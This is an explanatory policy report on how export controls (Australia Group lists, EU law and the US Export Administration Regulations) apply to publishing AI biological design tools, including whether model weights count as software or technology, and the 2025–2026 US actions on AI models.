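# Export controls and the open release of AI biological design tools

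## What are biological design tools and export controls?

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts. Researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines and to study how proteins work. Many come from university laboratories and small companies, which often put them online for anyone to download. Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge leave a country or reach foreign persons.

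Suppose a university laboratory uploads a model that designs proteins to a public website, and someone in another country downloads it. The laboratory has quite possibly exported the model, since some legal definitions of "export" cover software that a person abroad can download. Whether it also needed a licence depends on whether the model is on a government's list of controlled items, and on whether posting it for everyone takes it outside the controls.

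### What goes into a design tool and what comes out

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. DNA carries the instructions for building proteins. Biologists write both proteins and DNA as strings of letters, and a model trained on enough of these strings, or on measured protein shapes, learns patterns that no one has to program by hand.

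Four kinds of tool show the range. A protein structure predictor takes a string of amino acids and estimates its folded shape. A protein generator proposes new proteins to match a shape or function that the user describes. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives AlphaFold2 as an example of a structure predictor and RFdiffusion as an example of a generator. A genome language model treats DNA as text and learns which letters tend to follow which. It can then estimate the effect of a mutation or write new sequences. The fourth kind is design software that drives a DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds DNA to order, by turning a digital sequence into something the machine can make. This software need not contain any AI, but it is the closest of the four to physical production, and software of this type is already on an international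 control list.

The first three produce information. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone must still synthesize and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical use. Many proposals for preventing misuse therefore focus on the step where a design is made into a molecule, mainly through synthesis screening, in which companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA check orders and customers for danger.

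Chatbots, by contrast, learn from ordinary text, including scientific papers and discussion forums, and answer in words. In Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the main concern about chatbots is that they make existing knowledge accessible to more people. Moulange and colleagues describe the worry about design tools as a higher ceiling of harm: a skilled user might make something worse than what is found in nature. Chatbots can now operate scientific software for users, which blurs the line between the two, but the distinction still matters for regulation, partly because of cost. According to 2023 figures collected by Moulange and colleagues, RoseTTAFold, a popular structure predictor, had 130 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took four weeks to train on eight graphics chips, for about $10,000. GPT-4, then the leading chatbot model,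 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters and cost about $63 million. A government can keep track of the few companies able to spend $63 million, but a great many university departments can afford $10,000.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools that the analysts examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. This is a minimal requirement, since a tool with public code but private weights would meet it, and the difference between code and weights is large in practice.

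A trained tool consists of code, weights and training data. The code sets out the model's structure and the steps for running it. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and the training data are the sequences and structures it learned them from. Anyone with the code and the weights can run the tool on their own computer without the data. A competent group with only the code can train a working model, but it must first find data and pay for the training. The data matter most to people who want to rebuild a tool or extend it to something its makers left out.

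Open release means putting both code and weights online for anyone to download, use and change, which sends the whole capability across borders. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them. Under managed access, the developer gives the tool only to vetted users, or keeps the weights on a server and lets outsiders send in requests, so that only the answers cross the border. A developer can also take a middle course and publish a database of results. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, for example, lets visitors look up predicted structures without running a model.

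### How an export control works

Suppose a European company wants to sell a 50-litre fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, to a vaccine maker overseas. The fermenter is a dual-use item, meaning it has both peaceful and weapons uses. The company first checks the control list, which describes items by their technical traits. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), the international model for such lists, covers certain fermenters of 20 litres or more. The list that binds the company is Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), and any item on it needs an authorisation before it leaves the Union.

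The company then applies to its national authority for a licence. Officials look at the buyer as much as at the goods. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) lists factors such as whether the stated use makes sense for this buyer, whether any government has refused the same buyer before, the role of middlemen in the deal, and how likely the item is to end up with terrorists. The destination also matters, and the guidelines let governments speed up licences for countries with excellent non-proliferation records. European law has general authorisations, which any exporter may use for certain countries on set conditions.

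A ten-litre fermenter falls below the threshold, but its sale may still need a licence under a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items. In the European Union, exporters need a licence if the authority informs them that the item is or may be intended for a biological weapon. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

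Software and knowledge can be exported without a physical shipment, through an email to a colleague abroad, a download or a telephone call. This is called an intangible transfer. The European Union's definition of export expressly includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside its customs territory, and the exporter is whoever decides to do so. An EU laboratory that uploads a file is therefore fairly clearly exporting it if people outside the EU can download it. Definitions in other places are less explicit. The Australia Group's definition refers to an "actual shipment or transmission" out of the country, which describes an email better than a file posted on a website for download.

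American law also controls some transfers within the United States. Under *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there is a "deemed export". The section is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on dual-use exports run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people cannot readily read. British law has no deemed exports, according to the government's guidance for universities, *Export controls applying to academic research*. A foreign doctoral student could therefore need a licence to receive controlled source code in a Boston laboratory but not to receive the same code in a London one.

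An open upload may satisfy the definition of export, but the rest of the licensing procedure is hard to apply to it. An individual licence in the European Union covers one exporter and one end-user. A public download page has no known end-user and can be reached from anywhere with an internet connection, so officials have no specific recipient to assess. They could only approve the release for the whole world or refuse it. The usual catch-all triggers are also hard to apply, since a researcher who posts a model rarely knows who will download it or why. A warning from the authority would be a more realistic trigger.

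### The two-part test

A tool that its makers post online generally needs an export licence only if it appears on a control list and is not exempt because it is public. Catch-all controls can also require a licence for an unlisted tool.

In the Australia Group's rules and European law, this exemption covers software or technology "in the public domain", meaning that it has been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Material under ordinary copyright terms can still qualify. The equivalent term in US dual-use law is "published", which includes posting on a website open to the public. The definition appears in *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations.

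Applying this exemption to a first release seems circular, because a laboratory asking whether it may post a listed tool would make the tool exempt by posting it. The British guidance *Export controls applying to academic research* resolves this by treating work as in the public domain only once the public can access it. A researcher therefore needs a licence to send controlled material to a reviewer overseas before publication, but not afterwards. The University of Cambridge's *Publications and export controls* likewise warns staff that intending to publish research does not make it public. Taken literally, the rule means that a British laboratory could need a licence to email a listed model to a collaborator abroad, but not to send the same file after posting the model publicly.

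Under managed access, only vetted users can get a tool, so it is not available without restriction and cannot be in the public domain. If the tool is on an export control list, a cautious developer who vets each foreign user may need licences that one who releases it to everyone does not.

The exemption also may not hold against a catch-all control. Imperial College London tells its researchers that the academic exemptions do not apply where end-use controls do, because concerns about weapons take precedence. It is hard to see how that would work for a file already on thousands of computers. But a government that warned a laboratory about a particular tool before its release might have more power than the two-part test alone suggests.

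### Why biology has export controls, and what the Australia Group is

The underlying obligation comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975 and has 189 states parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Article III bars parties from transferring these weapons or from assisting, encouraging or inducing others in any way to make or acquire them. Licensing exports is one way to meet that obligation, because it lets a government stop a sale that would help a weapons programme. Article X, however, commits parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Neither article mentions software, but governments could cite Article III in support of licensing the release of design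 tools, or Article X against it.

The Convention says little about terrorists, and the Security Council addressed them in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004). The resolution requires every state, whether or not it has joined an export control group, to maintain effective export controls, with penalties, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials from non-state actors. "Related materials" means materials, equipment and technology that relevant treaties and arrangements cover or that states have put on their own control lists. UNICRI's *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), an explainer from a UN crime and justice institute, points out that the resolution leaves open which items the controls should cover. The resolution therefore does not settle whether they should cover a protein generator.

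The Australia Group, an informal group of 42 countries and the European Union, does most of the work of choosing which items to control. It agrees common control lists for chemical and biological items. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) recounts that the group began in 1985 with 15 states, after a UN investigation of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war showed that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. The group added biological weapons to its scope in 1991. It now keeps five lists, two for chemical items and three for pathogens, toxins and biological equipment. It decides by consensus, so a single participant can block a new entry.

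The Australia Group cannot make law, and according to its *Introduction*, participants "do not undertake any legally binding obligations". A new entry therefore binds laboratories only once it is written into national or European law. In the European Union, the Commission adds the change to Annex I and national authorities issue the licences. In the United States, BIS amends the EAR. Each government also makes its own licensing decisions. Participants have agreed to consult one another before licensing a sale that another has refused, but this commitment is political and does not cover refusals under catch-all controls.

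Many countries outside the Australia Group nonetheless copy its lists into their own law. Russia and China are not members. China has sponsored UN resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology that criticise such export control groups. Countries in the Non-Aligned Movement have long argued that the group conflicts with the exchange that Article X promises. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* records this objection and the participants' reply that their licensing serves the same goals as the treaty.

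New technology is especially hard for a body that controls items by listing them. A list entry needs stable technical traits, such as a volume in litres. Brockmann observes that in a young field those traits are still changing, while governments worry about losing research and trade. In the meantime, many participants prefer to talk to developers and rely on catch-all controls. The Australia Group (2026) updated its lists and discussed AI at its June 2026 meeting in Paris, but the chair's statement only noted "both its benefits and risks" when it addressed AI.

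## Do the Australia Group's lists cover design software?

The Australia Group's lists cover design software only if it is made for DNA synthesizers. They have no entry for AI models that predict or design proteins or genomes. A laboratory will therefore rarely need a licence under the lists to email such a model to a colleague abroad, and one that posts the model publicly can also rely on the public-domain exemption. The main doubt is about model weights, which fit poorly into the lists' categories.

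### What item 10 says

The 1 October 2025 version of the Australia Group's list of biological equipment has eleven items, all physical equipment such as fermenters, freeze-dryers and spraying systems. Software appears only under item 10. That item covers machines that synthesize nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) if they are at least partly automated and designed to make continuous strands longer than 0.5 kilobases, or 500 letters of genetic code. It also covers software that is both "designed for" those machines and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". The list does not define a functional genetic element, but biologists would include a gene, or a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on.

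A protein generator meets neither condition. Its makers did not design it for a synthesizer, and it generates amino acid sequences without building anything. A genome language model comes closer because it generates DNA sequences directly, but it only produces text, and the entry requires software that can both design and build.

The entry's history counts against a wider reading, in which every DNA design tool could be in some sense "designed for" synthesizers because a designed sequence is of little practical use until a machine makes it. When the United States proposed its own version, it described the target as software "for the operation of" these machines. That sounds like a control program, not a research model that someone might use months before ordering any DNA.

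Combined products are harder to classify. If a synthesizer company built a genome language model into the program that runs its machine, the package could meet both conditions. If the company sold the model separately, the model would probably fall outside the entry. The remaining program might too, if it could no longer design anything. Whether the same capability needs a licence could therefore depend on how the company packaged it.

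### How the software entry came about

The Australia Group listed certain synthesizers before it listed the software. It agreed to add the machines in 2017, and WorldECR (2018), a trade publication on export controls, reported the following April that the United States had added them to its own control list, in entry 2B352.

The United States then seems to have led the way on software. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set up a process for identifying "emerging technologies" that need controls and directs the government to propose those controls to the international export control groups. In November 2020 BIS proposed a control on synthesizer software. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2021), BIS had found that people could use the software to run listed synthesizers and make pathogens and toxins without first acquiring controlled genetic material. Licences for samples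 of dangerous organisms would then offer less protection.

Australia Group participants provisionally accepted the entry at an online meeting in May 2021. They adopted it through a "silence procedure", under which a measure becomes final if no participant objects by a set date. The decision became final on 6 August 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands Controls on Exports of Software* (2021). The American rule, which created entry 2D352, took effect on 5 October, eleven months after the proposal.

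The new control was modest in scope. Exporters could send the software to 42 countries without a licence, most of them Australia Group participants, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. China and Brazil are not among them. A companion entry, 2E001, extended the control to technology for developing the software, which could include proprietary algorithms or design specifications, according to the summary. The deemed export rule applies to that technology too. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 15 additional licence applications, with a total paperwork cost of $230, according to the text of its final rule, *Commerce Control List* (2021).

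### What commenters objected to

Four respondents commented on the American proposal, and one raised an objection that applies well beyond synthesizers. The respondent complained that BIS, by using the words "capable of", gave too little weight to what a product is for. The control might cover a program because of a function that its makers never intended and its users seldom need, and an exporter might not know about that function. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow" and would have left other exploitable software uncontrolled.

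For synthesizer software, BIS has the stronger argument, because the entry is already limited to software designed for a listed machine. The objection would be much stronger against a rule for AI models that kept "capable of" but dropped that condition. A genome language model can generate a great many sequences, both harmless and harmful, and its developers cannot test them all, so an entry based on capability alone could cover most models in the field.

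Another respondent argued that "technology" in the 2018 Act did not include software, so BIS had no power to treat software as an emerging technology. BIS answered that the Act's term "technologies" covers goods, software and technical information. If that reading is right, American officials could use the same process for model weights without first deciding which category the weights belong to.

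One respondent supported the control, partly out of concern that people could tamper with the safety screening built into benchtop synthesizers if the operating software were easy to get. This is an argument against making the software public at all, but the Australia Group's entry does not prevent publication, because public-domain software is exempt.

In the remaining comments, respondents asked BIS to coordinate with other countries and consult industry, and one worried about research with allies. BIS replied that the Australia Group had now adopted the control and that most allies would need no licence. It also rejected a claim that the software already fell under the separate American controls on military items. None of the comments in the rule's summary dealt with AI models or with researchers who post software for free.

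### From 1.5 to 0.5 kilobases

The software entry covers more than it did in 2021, although its wording has not changed, because it depends on how the list defines the machines. The Australia Group's list of 30 November 2022 covered machines that made strands longer than 1.5 kilobases with error rates below 5% in a single run. The October 2025 list lowered the length to 0.5 kilobases and removed the error-rate condition. Three letters of DNA encode one amino acid, so the threshold fell from the length of a gene for a protein of about 500 amino acids to that for one of about 166. The new wording also makes clear that a synthesizer counts even if it has no assembler, the part that joins short strands into longer ones. The entry now covers software for these additional machines if the software can design and build functional genetic elements.

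The change most likely dates from 2025. Participants agreed to update and add to the lists at the group's annual plenary in July 2025, and the list with the lower threshold is dated less than three months later. They had also updated the lists in June 2024, as Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024) reported. But the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), the American rule that carried out the 2023 and 2024 decisions, does not mention nucleic acid synthesizers. It mentions new controls on peptide synthesizers, which make short chains of amino acids, and revised controls on centrifugal separators.

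National lists follow at different speeds:

- **United States.** The American entry used the 1.5-kilobase threshold and the error rate in 2021. The December 2024 rule apparently left both alone, and it is unclear whether BIS has adopted the new threshold since.
- **European Union.** The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that the EU list published in November 2025 reflected decisions from 2024, a lag of about a year. A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a customs software company, does not mention synthesizers among the main changes, though it says the update also amended "certain control parameters".
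- **United Kingdom.** The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced amendments to reflect the Australia Group's 2025 changes. An updated version, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), gave 1 December 2026 as the date they were due to take effect. Neither version names the synthesizer entry.

If participants did agree on the lower threshold in 2025, the British and European updates should include it. A program could therefore be on the Australia Group's list for at least a year without being on the lists that bind exporters.

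### What the exemptions leave out

One of the Australia Group list's two exemptions for software covers software in the public domain. A tool with an ordinary open-source licence fits this exemption easily. A tool whose licence forbids commercial use probably fits too, since copyright restrictions do not affect the exemption. A tool that users can download only after promising not to pass it on fits much less well, because that promise restricts further dissemination.

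The other exemption covers software that is generally available to the public. To qualify, the software must be sold from stock at retail without restriction, including online, and the buyer must be able to install it without substantial further help. This exemption was evidently written for packaged commercial software. It could cover a paid design program that anyone may buy on a website. A free research model is not "sold", so its makers would rely on the public-domain exemption instead.

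A third exemption, for basic scientific research, applies to technology but not to software in the list's text, so it may not protect university researchers as they might expect. The work must also aim principally at new knowledge of fundamental principles and must not be "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Building a model to study how proteins evolve might qualify as basic research, while building one to design better antibodies probably would not, even if the same laboratory did both.

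### Are model weights software or technology?

Whether model weights count as software depends on two definitions in the list. The list defines software as a collection of one or more "programs" (or "microprograms", a low-level variety) fixed in a tangible medium. A program, in turn, is a series of instructions for some task that a computer can run, either directly or after conversion.

On a literal reading, weights are not software, because a weights file contains only numbers. The instructions are in the code, which reads the weights as a spreadsheet program reads a spreadsheet. The opposing argument is that this comparison understates what weights do, since the same code with different weights can behave like an entirely different tool. Ordinary programs also contain stored constants that nobody treats as a separate legal object. An official could reasonably say that code and weights released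 together form one program, but this is harder to say of weights sent alone to someone who already has the code.

The list defines technology as "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production', or 'use' of a product". It can take the form of technical data, examples of which include "models, formulae, tables". Weights are large tables of numbers, and researchers call the whole system a model. The match is partly a coincidence of wording, since the surrounding examples are blueprints, diagrams and manuals, which people can read. But the definition does not require the information to be readable by people, and it expressly includes material recorded on disk.

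The word "necessary" is a larger obstacle. Technology is controlled only if it is directly associated with a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment. A general protein generator is not specific to any of these, and someone can usually make a given protein without it. The case for control is stronger for a model fine-tuned on one listed virus to predict the effects of changes to it. The list's definition of "development" includes design research and design analysis, and such a model might well supply both. Even then, officials would have to show that the information was necessary, not merely helpful, for developing the listed item.

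Each classification has different consequences:

- **If weights are software,** the list reaches them only through item 10, because software controls apply only where the list specifically says so. Participants would need to agree a new entry to control any other design tool.
- **If weights are technology,** some specialised models may already be controlled through their connection with a listed pathogen or toxin. Developers could then claim the exemption for basic research, but they would face a vaguer rule, and one that applies only "to the extent permitted by national legislation".
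- **If weights are neither,** a developer could need a licence to send a colleague the code of a listed tool but not the weights that make it work. A new entry could avoid this result by naming weights expressly.

Under the Australia Group's text, whether a design tool is classified as software or technology makes no difference for an open release, because both have a public-domain exemption. The classification does matter for anything short of open release, such as a private transfer before publication or a download limited to vetted users.

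An answer from a model can count as technology, even when the developer keeps the weights on a server and sends only answers abroad. The list covers the transfer of technical data "by any means", including electronic media, and "technical assistance", which includes instruction and consulting. A detailed design for a listed toxin could therefore be a controlled export even if the model that produced it was not. The developer might have no practical way of knowing which of thousands of automated answers were controlled exports.

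### Four tools under the two-part test

The table applies the test from the previous section to the four kinds of tool introduced there. It is based on the Australia Group's own text and excludes catch-all controls.

| Tool | Is it on the list? | Sent privately or to vetted users abroad | Posted openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure predictor | No, unless it counts as technology for a listed pathogen or toxin | Usually no licence | No licence |
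| Protein generator | No, with the same exception, which is more plausible for a model specialised in a listed toxin | Usually no licence | No licence |
| Genome language model | No, with the same exception, which is more plausible for a model specialised in a listed virus | Usually no licence | No licence |
| Design software for a synthesizer | Yes, if the machine makes strands over 0.5 kilobases and the software can design and build functional genetic elements | Licence needed, depending on the destination | No licence, because of the public-domain exemption |

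The last column is the same for all four tools, so adding protein generators to the list would not by itself stop anyone from posting one. Participants would also have to change the exemption or write an exception to it. National law can differ, and American law has its own rules on when published software is exempt from controls.

### How participants change the list

Australia Group participants weigh four published *Factors for Consideration* when deciding whether to add, change or remove an item. They ask whether anyone has used or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons, whether it has significant potential for such use, whether a control would hinder weapons work, and whether governments could practically implement and enforce the control. The factors are "not prescriptive, restrictive or exhaustive", so an item does not have to satisfy all four.

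The 2021 software entry shows that participants will act without a known case of misuse, since the American finding rested on what the software could do. Design tools could be judged to have similar potential for misuse, but they would have more trouble meeting the factors on usefulness and enforcement. Synthesizer software is tied to a physical machine that a company makes and ships, usually to customers it knows. A protein generator from a university isn't tied to such a machine, and the university has no customer list for it.

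Drafting a control on design models would be difficult but not unprecedented, because the group's pathogen list already identifies some genetic material by its effects. In the current version (Australia Group, 2026), "endow or enhance pathogenicity" covers sequences likely to make an organism more usable for deliberately causing disease. A similar test would be harder to apply to a model, because an official would have to judge everything the model might produce rather than one sequence.

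Participants could also address design software without adding a new control. The equipment list ends with four items for "awareness raising guidelines", which alert industry to goods that need no licence under the list, such as small fermenters and certain agricultural drones. None of the four is software, but participants could add it. The Australia Group also publishes handbooks to help officials apply its lists, and these would be an obvious place to explain how to treat model weights.

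The Australia Group can change its lists without waiting for its annual plenary. Participants hold a smaller meeting between plenaries, which took place in Prague in January 2026. The Group's *Control List of Dual-use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is dated 12 March, three months before that year's plenary. The 2021 software entry also came out of an implementation meeting, not a plenary.

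AI has been on the agenda of the two most recent plenaries. The chair's statement on the July 2025 meeting in Sydney (Australia Group, 2025) mentions AI's benefits and risks in almost the same words as the Australia Group's June 2026 statement. Both statements also report discussion of "effective controls governing Intangible Technology Transfer", but they do so under enforcement, separately from AI, and neither records whether anyone raised the open release of models.

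The repetition is weak evidence of how much work the group is doing on AI. Chairs' statements describe closed meetings in language that 42 countries and the European Union can accept, and serious work on AI could be under way without appearing in them. The 2025 statement says that participants added new items to the lists, whereas the 2026 statement mentions only updates. Neither mentions an entry for AI models, and discussing AI at a plenary does not create a licensing duty.

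## Does US law treat posting a tool online as an export?

US law almost never requires an export licence to post a biological design tool openly online, even if the tool is on the US control list. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR", and unclassified software that anyone may obtain and pass on is not. So it rarely matters whether the upload meets the definition of an export. The definition matters much more for a tool that stays private or goes only to vetted users, because that tool may well remain subject to the EAR.

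### What counts as "published"

The exemption is in section 734.7 of the EAR. Under the current eCFR text, unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once anyone can get it and is free to pass it on. "Unclassified" refers to government secrecy, so leaking classified software does not remove it from the regulations.

The section gives five examples of how to publish:

- subscriptions, if any individual who wants one can obtain or buy it
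- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, meeting or trade show that the interested public can generally attend
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on websites available to the public
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge" to certain people, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it

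Most openly released design tools qualify for the exemption because their makers post them on public websites. The example about subscriptions suggests that a tool can still qualify if its makers charge for it or require users to sign up. It would probably not qualify if they refused some applicants or made users promise not to share the files. As in the Australia Group's text, the exemption covers both technology and software, so model weights can qualify whichever of the two they are.

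Section 734.7 withholds the exemption from certain encryption software and from files for making guns, but it has no such exception for biology and does not require anyone to ask BIS before posting. The wording leaves one small gap. A company's listed tool is still unpublished at the moment of upload, so a very literal official could call the upload an unlicensed export. Under that reading, the section's example about websites would cover almost nothing, since every file on a public website was once private.

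Military items have a stricter rule. The State Department controls them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which define the public domain in 22 CFR 120.34. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that information qualifies as public domain only if it was released through a channel listed in the ITAR, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of a kind ordinarily published. Moulange and colleagues point out that the State Department has no exemption for information posted on the internet.

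This difference will rarely affect a design tool. The ITAR cover information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a "defense article", and a general protein generator is not specific to any weapon. A model that a contractor built for a military programme might be specific to one, and putting it online would not by itself exempt it from the ITAR. Moulange and colleagues concluded in 2023 that, without guidance from the agencies, it was unclear how the two sets of rules apply to biological design tools.

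### Research that its authors intend to publish

University researchers have a second exemption, which applies before anything is public. Under section 734.8 of the EAR (Government Publishing Office, 2024 edition), technology or software that arises from fundamental research and "is intended to be published" is not subject to the regulations. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. This definition is more favorable to design tools than the Australia Group's exemption for basic research, so a laboratory that builds a model to design better antibodies could qualify in the United States.

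The exemption depends on the researchers being free to publish. A university can still briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, and a sponsor can check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's proprietary information. A contract that lets the sponsor veto publication would normally end the exemption, at least until the restriction expires or the sponsor removes it.

Researchers can also voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review before publication. The work still counts as intended for publication, and so keeps the exemption, if they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. The section has no similar provision for review by a private biosecurity organisation. Asking such an organisation for advice should not affect the exemption, because the researchers can ignore the advice, but a binding promise to follow it looks more like a restriction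 on publication.

### One tool at four stages

A university laboratory in Chicago might fine-tune a genome language model on one listed virus to help other researchers update a vaccine. This example assumes that officials would treat the model as controlled technology because of its link to the virus, which is currently the most plausible way for an AI design tool to be on the list.

A laboratory can let a doctoral student from abroad work on an unpublished model without a licence if the project is fundamental research and the laboratory intends to publish the model. The exemption covers only what the research produces, so the laboratory may need a licence to give the student a controlled model that a company has lent it as a starting point. It may also need one for its own model if it has accepted a sponsor's restrictions. In either case, giving the student controlled technology would be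 a deemed export to the student's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The laboratory next sends a draft paper, with the weights, to a co-author in Brazil and to a journal's reviewers. Section 734.7 treats material as published when researchers submit it to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or people conducting fundamental research, provided they intend to make it public if it is accepted. The section mentions computer-readable datasets and algorithms, so it should readily cover a weights file. By contrast, a British laboratory could need a licence to send the same controlled file to a reviewer overseas.

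Suppose the reviewers worry about misuse, and the laboratory decides to give the weights only to vetted virologists who agree not to pass them on. The model is then no longer available without restriction. Under a note to section 734.8, research results become subject to the EAR once someone decides to keep them "restricted or proprietary". The laboratory must now check whether each foreign recipient needs a licence, and the doctoral student who helped build the model could need one too.

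Finally, the laboratory stops vetting users and posts everything on a public website. The model is now published, which puts it outside the EAR, and anyone in the world can download it.

The laboratory faces export rules while it limits access to the model, but not once it makes the model public. Each rule makes sense on its own, because officials gain little by controlling information that is already public and have more reason to supervise a transfer to a known person. Together, however, the rules give developers a reason to be less cautious. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue more broadly that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from them.

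Keeping the weights on a server in Chicago does not fully solve the problem, because the model's answers still go abroad. Just Security argues that an answer written for one user is not "published" merely because the public can use the model. The laboratory would probably be the exporter of any controlled answer, because it decides who gets access. Civil liability under the export rules is strict, so being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the laboratory. If the laboratory releases the weights instead, users can generate the same answers on their own computers without the laboratory transmitting anything.

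In tests reported by Just Security, the Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation, put straightforward questions to general-purpose models from four leading American developers. Each model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled in at least one category of military item. The results suggest that answers containing export-controlled information are a practical concern, although the testers did not build anything to check the answers. Because the models were general-purpose, the tests do not show how often a biological design tool would produce controlled information.

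### Why most gated tools still need no licence

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence. Items without their own entry on the control list fall into a residual category called EAR99, and exporters can send them to most destinations without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, people and organisations on the government's restricted lists, and weapons uses. A general protein generator would almost certainly be EAR99, so its developer could give it to vetted users in Canada, Germany or India without applying for a licence, but would have to check that no user falls under an exception.

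Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. Just Security gives the example of controlled information that may go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence but may be off limits to a Russian in Russia. Export controls on gated release are therefore a small burden for most developers, mainly screening and record-keeping. The burden is serious for the few whose tools are closely tied to a listed pathogen, and those are also the tools for which vetting makes the most sense.

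### The 2025 control on model weights

The United States has added AI model weights to its control list once, in January 2025, and excluded open releases. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence, although companies based in 18 allied countries and partners could qualify for an exception.

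The "E" in 4E091 stands for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology for this purpose. The same rule described AI models as "software programs", which suggests that BIS regarded the weights as separate from the program that uses them. The classification would matter for an unpublished biological tool, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code.

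BIS excluded models with published weights from control, whatever their size. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, measuring power by the number of operations used in training. A more powerful open release could therefore have freed some closed models from control. BIS also excluded closed models made from a published one with limited extra training. At the time, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the entry's criteria.

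BIS gave two reasons for not controlling open weights. It said the exclusion was "consistent with its general practice", which is fairly good evidence that the agency does not regard posting a model as an unlicensed export. Its second reason, quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks", wording that left room for a different decision later.

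Among other dangers, BIS warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting help for making weapons. But entry 4E091 would not have covered today's typical design tools even if it had included open models. According to Moulange and colleagues, training the structure predictor RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and the entry's threshold was about 270,000 times higher.

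The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticised the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with countries the rule had put in a second tier, but did not mention the exclusion for open weights.

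A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and BIS promised to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule later. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the Diffusion Rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Entry 4E091 therefore remained in the text for some time, although officials had instructions not to enforce it.

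### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department next applied export controls to AI models without using the list. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These are general-purpose models, and the dispute concerned cyberattacks, not biology. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one.

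The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence from that moment on. BIS does not have to add the item to a list or ask the public for comments. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two legal provisions in the letter:

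- **Section 744.22 of the EAR** covers exports for military-intelligence purposes in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce nonetheless applied the order to foreign nationals of every country, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.
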